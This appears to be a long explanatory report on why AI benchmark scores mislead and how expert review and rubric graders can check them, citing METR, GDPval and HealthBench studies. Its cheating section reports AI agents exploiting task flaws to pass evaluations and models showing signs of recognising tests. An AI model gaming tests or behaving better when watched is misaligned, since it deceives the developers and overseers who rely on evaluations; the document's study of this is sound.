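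Careful checking in advance reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. Software developers, 93 in all, reviewed the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with three people examining each one. The research organisation Epoch AI nevertheless labels the benchmark "Flawed" on *SWE-bench Verified*, the page where it publishes its own test results, and estimates that 5 to 10% of the tasks contain errors.

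Scores can also be much too low. In one test described by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 had to help a customer book a flight. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the expected solution, but the grader marked it as a failure, arguably wrongly. On CORE-Bench, which asks AI agents to reproduce the results of published research, the same model's score rose from 42% to 95% after Anthropic corrected grading errors and replaced a restrictive setup.

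Scores on coding benchmarks also depend on the test setup. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the software around the models, the test environments and the limits on how much text a model could use. When it ran key models again, their scores on SWE-bench Verified rose significantly. A developer who compares a new model's score in a new setup with an old score from an old setup can't tell whether the model or the setup produced the gain.

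Errors that lower a score are probably easier to find than errors that raise it, because developers investigate failures and seldom reread successes. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task in all of a hundred attempts, the task is usually broken. Developers have no equally simple warning when every model passes a task with bad work. In OpenAI's audit, the engineers' most common choice for a task's main fault was insufficient tests in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent review chose that fault in only 4.1%.

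### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when leading systems score so high that it no longer separates them. FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. When its Tier 4 opened in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

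That score is an achievement, and the test was useful for fourteen months. But a developer whose model already solves nearly every problem can't use Tier 4 to tell whether a change has made it better at mathematics. Tasks that the model always solves are also useless as a source of reward.

Saturation is an old problem. For years, researchers tested new methods on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), current methods classify about 99.87% of its images correctly. On a test set of 10,000 images, that leaves 13 mistakes to improve on. Benchmarks now saturate faster. SWE-Bench Pro went from hard to nearly saturated in eight months, and if 30% of its tasks are broken, it stopped being a reliable way to compare models well before they reached 80%.

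Developers can still use a saturated benchmark to catch regressions. Anthropic moves tasks that its agents have learned to pass into a suite that it runs continuously. The agents should score close to 100% on this suite, so any drop indicates that something has broken. But to measure further progress, someone has to write harder tasks, and their scores can't be compared with the old ones.

Some researchers have proposed dynamic benchmarks, in which people keep adding tasks that current models fail. However, *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a proof that progress under such a scheme can stall after a few rounds.

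### Contamination and training to the test

When researchers wrote new questions similar to those in GSM8K, models did significantly worse on them than on the originals. Bean and colleagues think contamination is the likely reason. They recommend that designers keep some tasks secret and build in checks for contamination. They also note that a benchmark can become less useful even if no model ever sees its questions. Researchers keep the methods that do well on it, and over the years those methods come to fit that particular test.

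Agents can also come across the answers during the test. NIST, the US government's standards institute, calls it solution contamination when an agent solves a task with information that would not be available in the situation the test imitates. SWE-bench Verified is one of its examples. To prevent this, Epoch AI runs that benchmark without network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human solution.

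A less obvious problem arises when a developer trains on the kind of task in the test and never touches the test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured its effect on 56 language models. They wanted to know whether models from after November 2023 were better than older ones that had used the same amount of computing power in training. To find out, they fitted the equation

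$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

Here $A$ is the model's accuracy, $C$ is the computing power used to train it, and $c_e$ is the point at which a model starts to beat guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, and $\epsilon$ is noise. The quantity of interest is $\theta$, the average advantage of newer models over older ones.

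The newer models' advantage over the older ones was 7 points on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K. The team then gave every model the same additional training on tasks similar to the benchmark's and retested them. The advantage fell to half a point on both benchmarks, which is indistinguishable from zero. The older models had gained a great deal from the extra training and the newer ones very little, presumably because they had already practiced such tasks.

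A further experiment suggests that the newer models had practised the multiple-choice format rather than memorised the answers. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, are usually scored by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no advantage under this method, but they had a large one when the team presented the same questions as multiple choice, as in MMLU. If the answers had leaked, the newer models should have had an advantage in both formats.

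The experiment shows that a lead of 19 points can come from a very small amount of extra training compared with what it takes to build the model. It doesn't prove that the newer models were no better at mathematics. The extra training for GSM8K consisted of about 600,000 worked examples, and the older models may have learned some mathematics from them as well as the style of the test.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues report a related pattern in alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend. Their experiments at Anthropic, on older Claude models, used a test that put each model in fictional ethical dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but made no difference in separate audits of the model's behaviour, so someone who looked only at the score would have counted this training as a success.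 Training the model to advise other people on ethical dilemmas, a rather different task, cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero.

### Cheating and recognising tests

A model can also earn a score by exploiting a flaw in the task, which is a form of reward hacking. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports finding such behaviour in every one of its capability evaluations. A model that does this may appear to have an ability it lacks.

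How often agents cheat varies widely between models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which they cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, while Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

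These rates describe Gray Swan's scenarios, so they can't be meaningfully subtracted from a model's score on another benchmark. They do show that two models may reach the same score in very different ways. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the items are sound. The SWE-Bench Pro audit was possible because that benchmark's tasks were public.

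Counts of cheating also omit any cases that go unnoticed. NIST had people confirm each case that its transcript-reading tool detected, but warns that the tool may have missed others. NIST expects the problem to grow if more capable models also get better at finding new ways to cheat.

A test of behaviour is also a poor guide to ordinary use if the model recognises the test and behaves better because of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. These signs don't establish that the model would have behaved differently if it hadn't known. But they make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, and adding more tests of the same kind won't fix that.

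### Qualities that few benchmarks cover

Even a sound benchmark that no model has gamed covers only certain qualities, and companies narrow the range further by choosing which results to advertise. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned when they announced 139 model releases in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% were mentioned by only one developer, and 38.5% for only one release. A customer comparing two companies' models would often have found no test that both had reported.

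Mathematics featured heavily in the benchmarks that several companies shared. Among the 15 most popular, tests that include mathematics received 41.7% of the mentions, though this counts broad exams such as MMLU, in which mathematics is one subject among many. A growing share of the people who make benchmarks also work in the industry. For benchmarks published in 2025, 49.3% of authors worked at companies and 33.0% at universities.

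Baack and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks that companies highlight serve more to tell a story of progress than to compare models. Their data are good evidence of what companies advertise but weaker evidence of what they work on, because developers run many internal tests that they never mention in announcements.

In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) studied what alignment benchmarks leave out. Two outside coders read the documentation of 16 benchmarks and rated each one from 0 to 2 on eight aspects of how a system works with its user. The coders agreed closely, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

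None of the 16 benchmarks scored whether an answer helps the user check it, for example by pointing out what is uncertain or citing evidence. In the main group of eleven, only one gave even partial credit for letting users control how the model does its work. These omissions often arise when designers turn raw material into a test. Chatbot Arena, where people talk to two anonymous models and vote for one, received partial credit on four of the eight aspects, while Arena-Hard, whose designers built it from Chatbot Arena's prompts, received partial credit on one.

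The study classifies what benchmarks score and doesn't show that models are bad at what the benchmarks leave out. Vishwarupe and colleagues deliberately chose influential benchmarks, so their figures don't describe alignment benchmarks in general. Their more basic argument doesn't depend on those figures. Suppose two hospitals use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes the question straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask about current medications and allergies before it recommends anything. The second system is safer, but a test of the model alone gives both the same score.

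A developer also can't assume that a fix for one model will work for another. The team gave three leading models the same instructions to help users check their answers, and had coders rate the transcripts without knowing which instructions the model had received. One model's ratings rose to the top of the scale, while another's did not change. Results also vary with how people use a system. In a trial of medical advice to the public, models did much better alone than with real users.

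### Ideas that score badly at first

Benchmarks also influence which research gets done. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that reliance on them suppresses ideas whose value appears only later. They borrow the biological term exaptation, for a trait that evolved for one function and later became important for another. For instance, some jaw bones in early mammals became part of the middle ear. A research idea can also find an unexpected use, but only if somebody keeps working on it until then. This is harder when reviewers and funders expect good benchmark results, because a new method has to compete with established ones that have had years of tuning.

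Neural networks are the main example of a method whose early benchmark scores understated its potential. In the late 1990s, a rival technique, the support vector machine, did better on the benchmarks of the day, and most of the field moved to it. Neural networks later became the basis of modern AI, once researchers had more data and faster processors. Machine translation followed a similar course. Researchers had published neural approaches by 1997, but statistical systems dominated until neural ones beat them on the standard tests. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, a method for producing realistic images, did not claim to outperform earlier methods, and one reviewer doubted that it was strong enough for the conference.

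These cases are evidence that poor benchmark scores can delay ideas, which is a weaker claim than the one Lotfi and colleagues make. The conference accepted the 2014 paper, and neural translation eventually won on the benchmarks. A benchmark also revived neural networks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how an eight-layer network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 and set off the boom in deep learning. Ideas that disappeared for good because of poor scores would be stronger evidence, but they are hard to identify or count.

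Lotfi and colleagues want to keep benchmarks. They note that before the late 1980s, AI researchers had no shared standard for settling disputes, which contributed to cycles of hype and disappointment. They propose using several kinds of evaluation, reserving some publication venues for work that benchmarks can't compare, and funding research over longer periods. They consider these changes especially important for safety research, since people have to work out what counts as a safe system before anyone can test for it.

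### Hardt's case for repair

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts nearly all of these criticisms. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he goes through the standard complaints and writes, "All of this is true." He then asks why benchmarks have worked anyway. Statisticians advise locking test data away, yet researchers put theirs on the internet and competed on it for years, and the field advanced.

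His answer is that rankings carry over from one benchmark to another even though scores don't. The models that did best on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, were largely the ones that did best on the far bigger ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that they made as unlike ImageNet as they could, except in size. When they trained the main image-recognition designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. If this holds generally, a developer can use a benchmark to choose the better of two versions without trusting the scores themselves.

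Researchers have tested this claim well for image classifiers, but those models had all trained on the same data. Language models train on different and often secret mixtures of data, and some have had far more training relevant to a given test than others. Hardt's remedy, like that of the study of the 56 models, is to give every model the same relevant training before the test.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this extra training on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement between two rankings by Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without the extra training, tau averaged 0.52, so a typical pair of benchmarks agreed on the order of about 76% of model pairs. With it, tau averaged 0.76, or agreement on about 88% of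 model pairs, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

This is strong evidence for the models they tested, none of which had more than 14 billion parameters. Nobody has shown that the method works on the largest commercial models, and outsiders could apply it to those only with the companies' cooperation. Ranking models after extra training shows which has the most potential for someone who plans to adapt it, but Zhang and colleagues still recommend ordinary testing for models that people will use as they are.

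An independent check supports the diagnosis more than the remedy. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) prepared one small mathematics model with several different sets of training examples. Its score on a single benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the set, so a tester could change the results by choosing a different set.

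Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs only one example with a known answer. They first train the model on that example to teach it the format. The model then answers each of the benchmark's own questions many times, and training rewards its most frequent answer without revealing the correct one. To check that models were not just fitting the test, Wang and Heckel trained them on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, and the results were nearly the same.

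They used this to examine published improvements in mathematical reasoning. Several teams had fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model and reported average gains of 27 points over the original. After equal preparation, the original nearly caught up with every version except one that had learned from the answers of a much stronger model. The preparation can also correct scores that are too low. On a benchmark of clinical decisions, it raised models that had done badly at first to an accuracy comparable to that of doctors. As in the earlier study, the preparation may add some ability as well as familiarity, and neither experiment fully separates the two.

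Hardt also thinks that better benchmark design would improve developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* supports this with a mathematical model that treats competition on a leaderboard as a game. It proves that under current benchmarks this game has no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer can gain by changing only its own strategy. If every model gets the same tuning before the test, then under mild conditions the game has exactly one equilibrium, which ranks the models by their underlying quality. No one has yet run a major leaderboard this way to see how companies respond.

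Hardt's essay offers no fix for two other problems. The first is that many leaderboards combine results from many tasks into one ranking, and theory shows that the more varied the tasks, the more sensitive the ranking is to irrelevant changes. For example, adding a few weak models can change the order of the best ones. The second problem arises when models surpass the people who evaluate them. Developers can use AI models as judges, and statisticians can partly correct the judges' biases with a small number of human labels. But when the new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

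Benchmarks can also agree with each other without being valid. The 24 benchmarks in the study by Zhang and colleagues are mostly multiple-choice tests, and after equal preparation a single underlying factor explained 86% of the variation in scores. Such tests could agree perfectly and still all fail to measure whether a user can check an answer or maintain the code. None of these studies compares the rankings with expert judgements or results from actual use.

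## Expert review of finished work

A developer can check how far to trust a benchmark score by asking professionals in the field to review some of the answers that passed. For example, a programmer who maintains a calendar program can notice that a patch works only in 2028, even though it passes every test. She can also reject working code that her colleagues would struggle to maintain.

### How a review works

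The developer should first draw a random sample of outputs, because a collection of impressive or embarrassing cases doesn't show how often the system's work is good enough. To save the reviewers' time, the developer may send them only the outputs that passed an automatic test and count the rest as failures. The reviewers should then also check a few of the failures, in case the test was wrong.

Next, the developer mixes in some work by people and hides who or what produced each output. Reviewers who know that a machine wrote something may judge it more harshly or leniently than they would a colleague's work.

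The reviewers then judge the work by the standards of their profession. For code, they decide whether they would add it to the project, which depends on more than whether it runs correctly. They also record the reason for each rejection and often estimate how much work remains.

Finally, the developer measures how consistent the reviewers' judgments are. Two good editors will disagree about a paragraph, and one editor may judge it differently a month later. The developer can have several people judge the same piece, or mix in work that the profession has already accepted and count how much of it the reviewers reject. Without this baseline, the developer can't tell how many rejections are due to faults in the AI's work.

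### Maintainers' verdicts on patches that passed

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a review of this kind for SWE-bench Verified. METR recruited four maintainers by email from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. Two of the four maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one maintains the documentation tool Sphinx, and one maintains the testing tool pytest. The three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

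The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, all from Epoch AI's benchmark runs. The tests had passed 265 of them and failed the other 31, which METR included to check its decision to count every failing patch as a rejection. The failing patches covered 27 tasks, and the tests had failed a valid patch in only one of those tasks, though METR had not chosen these patches at random.

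The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally do, in private copies of their projects restored to their state before the fix. They did not know who had written each patch. The maintainers reviewed the patches in waves, with no task appearing twice in a wave, and METR found no sign that they became harsher or more lenient when they saw a task again. The automatic checks that usually run during a review don't work on such old code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests in the patches, which favoured the models because a complete patch normally includes tests.

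For the noise baseline, METR resubmitted 47 human patches that the projects had originally accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They rated the average human patch as about 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of these rejections were probably personal judgements about finishing touches.

A model whose patches were all as good as the human ones would therefore get about 68%, and METR divides each model's acceptance rate by that figure. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the calculation is

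$$\frac{34\%}{68\%} = 50\%$$

The test scores need no such correction, because every human patch passes the tests.

On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 points below the test score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards, with a standard error of 2.7. Together these two gaps imply the following averages for the five models:

| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
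|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 57.6% | 22.7% | 34.9 |
| After adjustment | 57.6% | 33.4% | 24.2 |

The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline, which comes from only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points at the low end and 30 at the high end. The maintainers were clearly stricter than the tests, but 24 points is a rough estimate of how much stricter.

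Dividing by 68% also assumes that the maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they accepted 5% of bad patches, the model in the example would have produced acceptable work 46% of the time, not 50%. On the other hand, the 68% baseline may be too high, which would make the models look worse than they are. The human patches were already part of the projects, so a maintainer may have recognised some and accepted them for that reason.

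### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. For example, a calendar patch that works only in 2028 has a fault in its core functionality. A patch that keeps leap-day events but moves every event in March breaks other code. A patch that works but pastes the same forty lines into three files has poor code quality, which METR treats as the least serious of these faults.

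These reasons can distinguish models with similar test scores. In METR's sample, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on 63 tasks and GPT-5 on 61, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse. The reasons also show what improved when a score rose. Claude Opus 4 passed nine more tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches. The main improvement was that many patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed them and were faulted only for poor code quality. A developer who looked only at the score would see progress but would not know that code quality was the next thing to improve.

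METR also converted the results into task lengths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of passing the tests on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, but an even chance of satisfying the maintainers only on tasks that take about 8 minutes. The drop is reliable, but the exact lengths are less so, because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length and METR had to extrapolate.

### Is the gap growing?

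If test scores rise faster than maintainers' acceptance, developers may be teaching models to pass tests while neglecting other qualities maintainers want. METR looked for this by fitting one line to the five models' test scores over time and another to their acceptance rates. The gap between the lines grew by 9.6 points a year.

| Sample | Average gap, in points (standard error) | Yearly growth of the gap (standard error) |
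|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Without GPT-5 | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

This is weak evidence. The growth for all five models is less than two standard errors from zero, so it could easily be chance. It also depends heavily on one model. When METR repeated the analysis with only the models that were the best available at release, which excludes GPT-5, the growth fell to 4.1 points with a standard error three times as large. On scikit-learn, the gap appeared to shrink.

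The evidence for the gap itself is much stronger, since the gap is large in every row. Its size varies between projects, but Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the results can't show whether pytest has higher standards or had a stricter reviewer.

Each model had one attempt and could not revise its patch after comments, whereas human contributors usually revise theirs, so METR does not claim to have found a limit on what models can do. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then, so the 24-point figure applies to an earlier generation. A developer who wants the figure for a current model has to run the review again.

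### An earlier and harsher result

The study followed METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, which tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The model passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then read 15 of its patches and judged that all of them needed more work before a maintainer could accept them.

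Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke the project's formatting rules, and one did not work properly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each one, about a third of the time the original work had taken. The model had therefore done useful work that the verdict of "not acceptable" doesn't reflect.

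METR's staff rejected all four patches, but four is a small sample. If half of all such patches were acceptable, reviewers would still reject all four about one time in sixteen. The staff were also not the projects' maintainers and did not put any human patches through the same review. Besides chance, the harsher 2025 result has two likely causes. METR counted missing tests as a fault in 2025 but told the maintainers to ignore them in 2026, and the earlier tasks were much bigger, with human solutions changing over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study.

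### Blind comparisons across 44 occupations

Reviewers can also compare two pieces of work instead of accepting or rejecting one. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, applied this method to 44 occupations, including nursing, law, film editing and property sales. GDPval is a benchmark with fixed tasks, but its main scores come from people. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a slide deck, a spreadsheet or a legal document.

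Another professional from the same occupation then sees the request and two or more unlabelled products, ranks them and explains the ranking. In the main results, each model did each of 220 tasks three times, and three people graded each attempt against the human version. Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Graders rated its work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Because every comparison includes the human work, this method doesn't need a separate acceptance rate like METR's 68%.

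A win rate doesn't show how bad the losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to look at a sample of comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. The experts most often judged the work usable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% of the losses as bad or worse, including about 3% as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. An employer might reasonably refuse to use a model that usually wins but occasionally fails catastrophically.

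GDPval's tasks also leave out part of the job, because they state in full what the client wants, which a professional often has to figure out. When the team cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to infer the missing context.

Scores have since risen steeply. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) lists win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI did not state in the announcement whether professionals or an automated grader made these comparisons, so the rates may not be fully comparable with the 2025 results.

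Later launches gave no such figure. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) reports results on GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. GDPval-AA's chess-style Elo ratings rank models against each other and don't show how often they match a professional. OpenAI's September announcement of GPT-6 Astra had no GDPval score at all, according to an October 2026 article by the news site EconoTimes.

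Evidence that GDPval scores predict what people find useful is still thin. OpenAI's economists compared GPT-5.6's gains on GDPval tasks with the growth in business use of the company's most advanced models. The correlation across 19 types of department was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). That accounts for about 12% of the variation between departments, and with only 19 of them it could well be due to chance. Use also depends on price, habit and company policy, so a low correlation doesn't prove that the graders were wrong.

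### Cost, disagreement and taste

In GDPval, a grader's first review of a task took 109 minutes on average and cost $86 at typical wages. Doing the task took 404 minutes and cost $361, so reviewing it cost about a quarter as much. A full test of one model involved 1,980 comparisons, which at over an hour each is about a year's work for one person.

Expert review requires too many comparisons to guide most of the small decisions in development. If two versions of a model each win about half their comparisons, and the comparisons are independent, a developer needs around 770 per version before chance becomes an unlikely explanation for a difference of 5 percentage points in win rate. For a difference of 2 points, it needs about 4,800. Developers therefore mostly use experts to evaluate large changes and to check whether cheaper scores can be trusted.

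Experts also disagree with one another. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement between two graders averaged 71%. They scored each verdict as 1 if the model won, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the human won, and defined agreement as one minus the difference between the two graders' scores. Graders who tossed coins to pick winners would average 50%, so the professionals agreed well above chance but were far from applying a common standard. Averaging the verdicts of several graders reduces this noise, at several times the cost.

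Averaging grades doesn't remove preferences that the graders share. GDPval's graders could weigh style, layout and appearance along with accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, so their ranking depends partly on how much graders value appearance. Good layout is valuable to clients, but a developer who trains a model to do well with such graders may get work that looks better without being more correct.

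Hiding the source of the work is also difficult. The GDPval team removed model names from the files but left the text unchanged. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. These clues could have let graders' opinions of AI, or of one company, affect their grades. METR acknowledges that its maintainers may have guessed which patches were AI-written.

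A profession's standards can also change. METR expects that maintainers may judge code differently as AI agents write and review more of it. Acceptance rates from different years would then not be directly comparable, even with the same reviewers.

### When the model is right and the expert is wrong

The quality of a review is limited by the reviewer's knowledge. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. The specialists supplied the answers, most of them numbers that nobody could guess, and the team compared the models' final answers with those of the specialists.

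At first, GPT-6 Astra appeared to have got several problems wrong. The team went back to the specialists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. Once they corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every disputed case. Its final score was 49 out of 50, at an average cost of $2.33 per problem.

If the team had trusted the specialists' original answers, it would have marked the best model down for being more accurate than they were. Using those answers as a reward signal would have trained the model to repeat the specialists' mistakes. The team caught the errors because the answers were numbers that a specialist could recalculate. A reviewer who wrongly rejects a business plan or a legal argument has no comparable way to find out. Checking only the disagreements also misses problems on which the model and the specialist made the same mistake.

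Experts could still contribute something that no list of answers could. Chandra and colleagues observed that current agents, when asked to propose new research problems, concentrate on details that physicists might find uninteresting. They also found agents poor at switching to a related, easier problem when the original is too hard. They based these observations on their own experience and conversations, and could not quantify them. But the observations concern the choice of what to work on, and a physicist's judgement about that may remain useful even after models calculate better than any physicist.

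### From reasons for rejection to the next version

A rejection with a reason is much more useful for improving a model than a lower score. Patwardhan and colleagues grouped the graders' explanations by theme. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not fully followed the instructions. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, such as the black squares in over half of its PDF files.

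The team responded with general instructions that told GPT-5 to turn its documents into images and inspect them before submitting them. GPT-5 did so in 97% of attempts, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the model's win rate against professionals rose by 5 percentage points. Only the instructions changed, so the fix cost far less than retraining. The improvement also shows that part of the earlier gap came from a habit that was easy to correct.

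Developers can also use this information in training, but the remedy depends on the complaint. If maintainers reject a patch because it doesn't work, the model's developer can write a test that would have caught the problem and add it to the training tasks. If they reject it because the code is repetitive or ignores the project's conventions, a test helps little. The developer can instead show the model examples of accepted work, or reward it for meeting written criteria drawn from the maintainers' comments.

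A few hundred reviews are far too few to use directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, so developers need a cheaper grader that can apply the experts' criteria to each new attempt. METR suggested in 2025 that if AI models can do this grading well, the gap between passing tests and producing usable work is less likely to be a lasting barrier. Developers would still need experts to review the retrained model's work, because a model can learn to avoid the problems raised in earlier reviews without producing work that a maintainer would accept.

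## Turning expert judgement into rubrics and automated graders

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model by reinforcement learning on about 20,000 medical questions. They sampled 16 answers to each question, or about 320,000 answers in one pass. A physician working full time would need about 15 years to mark them at five minutes per answer.

To automate this work, experts write a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. An AI model, called a model grader, then scores another model's answers against these criteria. The developer asks experts to mark some fresh answers and compares their marks with the grader's. If the two agree well enough, the developer can use the grader to help choose between versions of a system or to supply the reward in training.

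### A rubric with five criteria

Suppose a user writes that one side of her father's face has suddenly drooped and his speech is slurred, and asks what to do. These are signs of a stroke. The table shows an invented rubric applied to one model's reply.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to call an ambulance at once | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Tells her to note when the symptoms began | +5 | No | 0 |
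| Explains that he may be having a stroke | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Tells her not to give him food or drink | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Suggests giving him aspirin | −8 | Yes | −8 |

Aspirin helps in many heart attacks but can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding in the brain. The reply earns 7 of the 20 available points, a score of 0.35. Without the aspirin advice, it would have scored 0.75.

The weights determine which faults matter most, sometimes in unintended ways. A reply that never mentions an ambulance but meets the other three positive criteria would score 0.50, higher than the reply in the table. A physician who thinks this ranking is wrong has to change the points.

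Some developers also give credit for avoiding a harmful statement. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) adds the points for criteria met and harms avoided, then divides by the sum of all the weights, ignoring minus signs. The reply then scores 15/28, or 0.54, and an empty reply scores 0.29 because it doesn't suggest aspirin. Both formulas rank replies to the same question in the same order, so the choice matters less for training than for interpreting the score.

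### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench, a benchmark built on rubrics of this kind, in May 2025. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, each ending in a message for the model to answer. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with 48,562 criteria in all, as Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports. Each criterion is worth up to ten points or carries a penalty, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model checks the answers against the criteria.

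OpenAI checked GPT-4.1's marks against those of physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports the result as a macro F1 of 0.709. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The score for "met" is high only if the grader finds most of the criteria that physicians marked as met and seldom adds others, and the score for "not met" is calculated the same way. The grader agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, and both rates ranged from 55% to 75%.

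This comparison used only 34 criteria that recur across conversations, for example on when to refer someone to emergency care. Nearly all of HealthBench's other criteria are specific to a single conversation, and the comparison is weaker evidence of how well GPT-4.1 applies them.

Borgohain and Mariathas also examined why physicians disagreed, using 60,896 of their judgements. Differences in leniency between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, so removing a few harsh markers would do little to reduce it. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of a disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Clearer test cases should therefore reduce disagreement somewhat, but missing context and ambiguity accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

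On the original HealthBench, OpenAI reported 32.0% for GPT-4o and 59.8% for its later reasoning model o3. In April 2026 it introduced HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* lists scores of 48.1 for GPT-5.4, 59.0 for the same model in a product for clinicians, and 43.7 for answers that physicians wrote with unlimited time and web access.

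The models may have outscored physicians because their answers were better, or because the criteria reward details that a busy clinician leaves out. HealthBench Professional discourages padding by deducting 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. The scores don't measure whether patients benefit, which researchers tested in a trial in Kenyan clinics. They already help guide product development, since OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists both versions of the benchmark among the evaluations the company uses to measure its progress.

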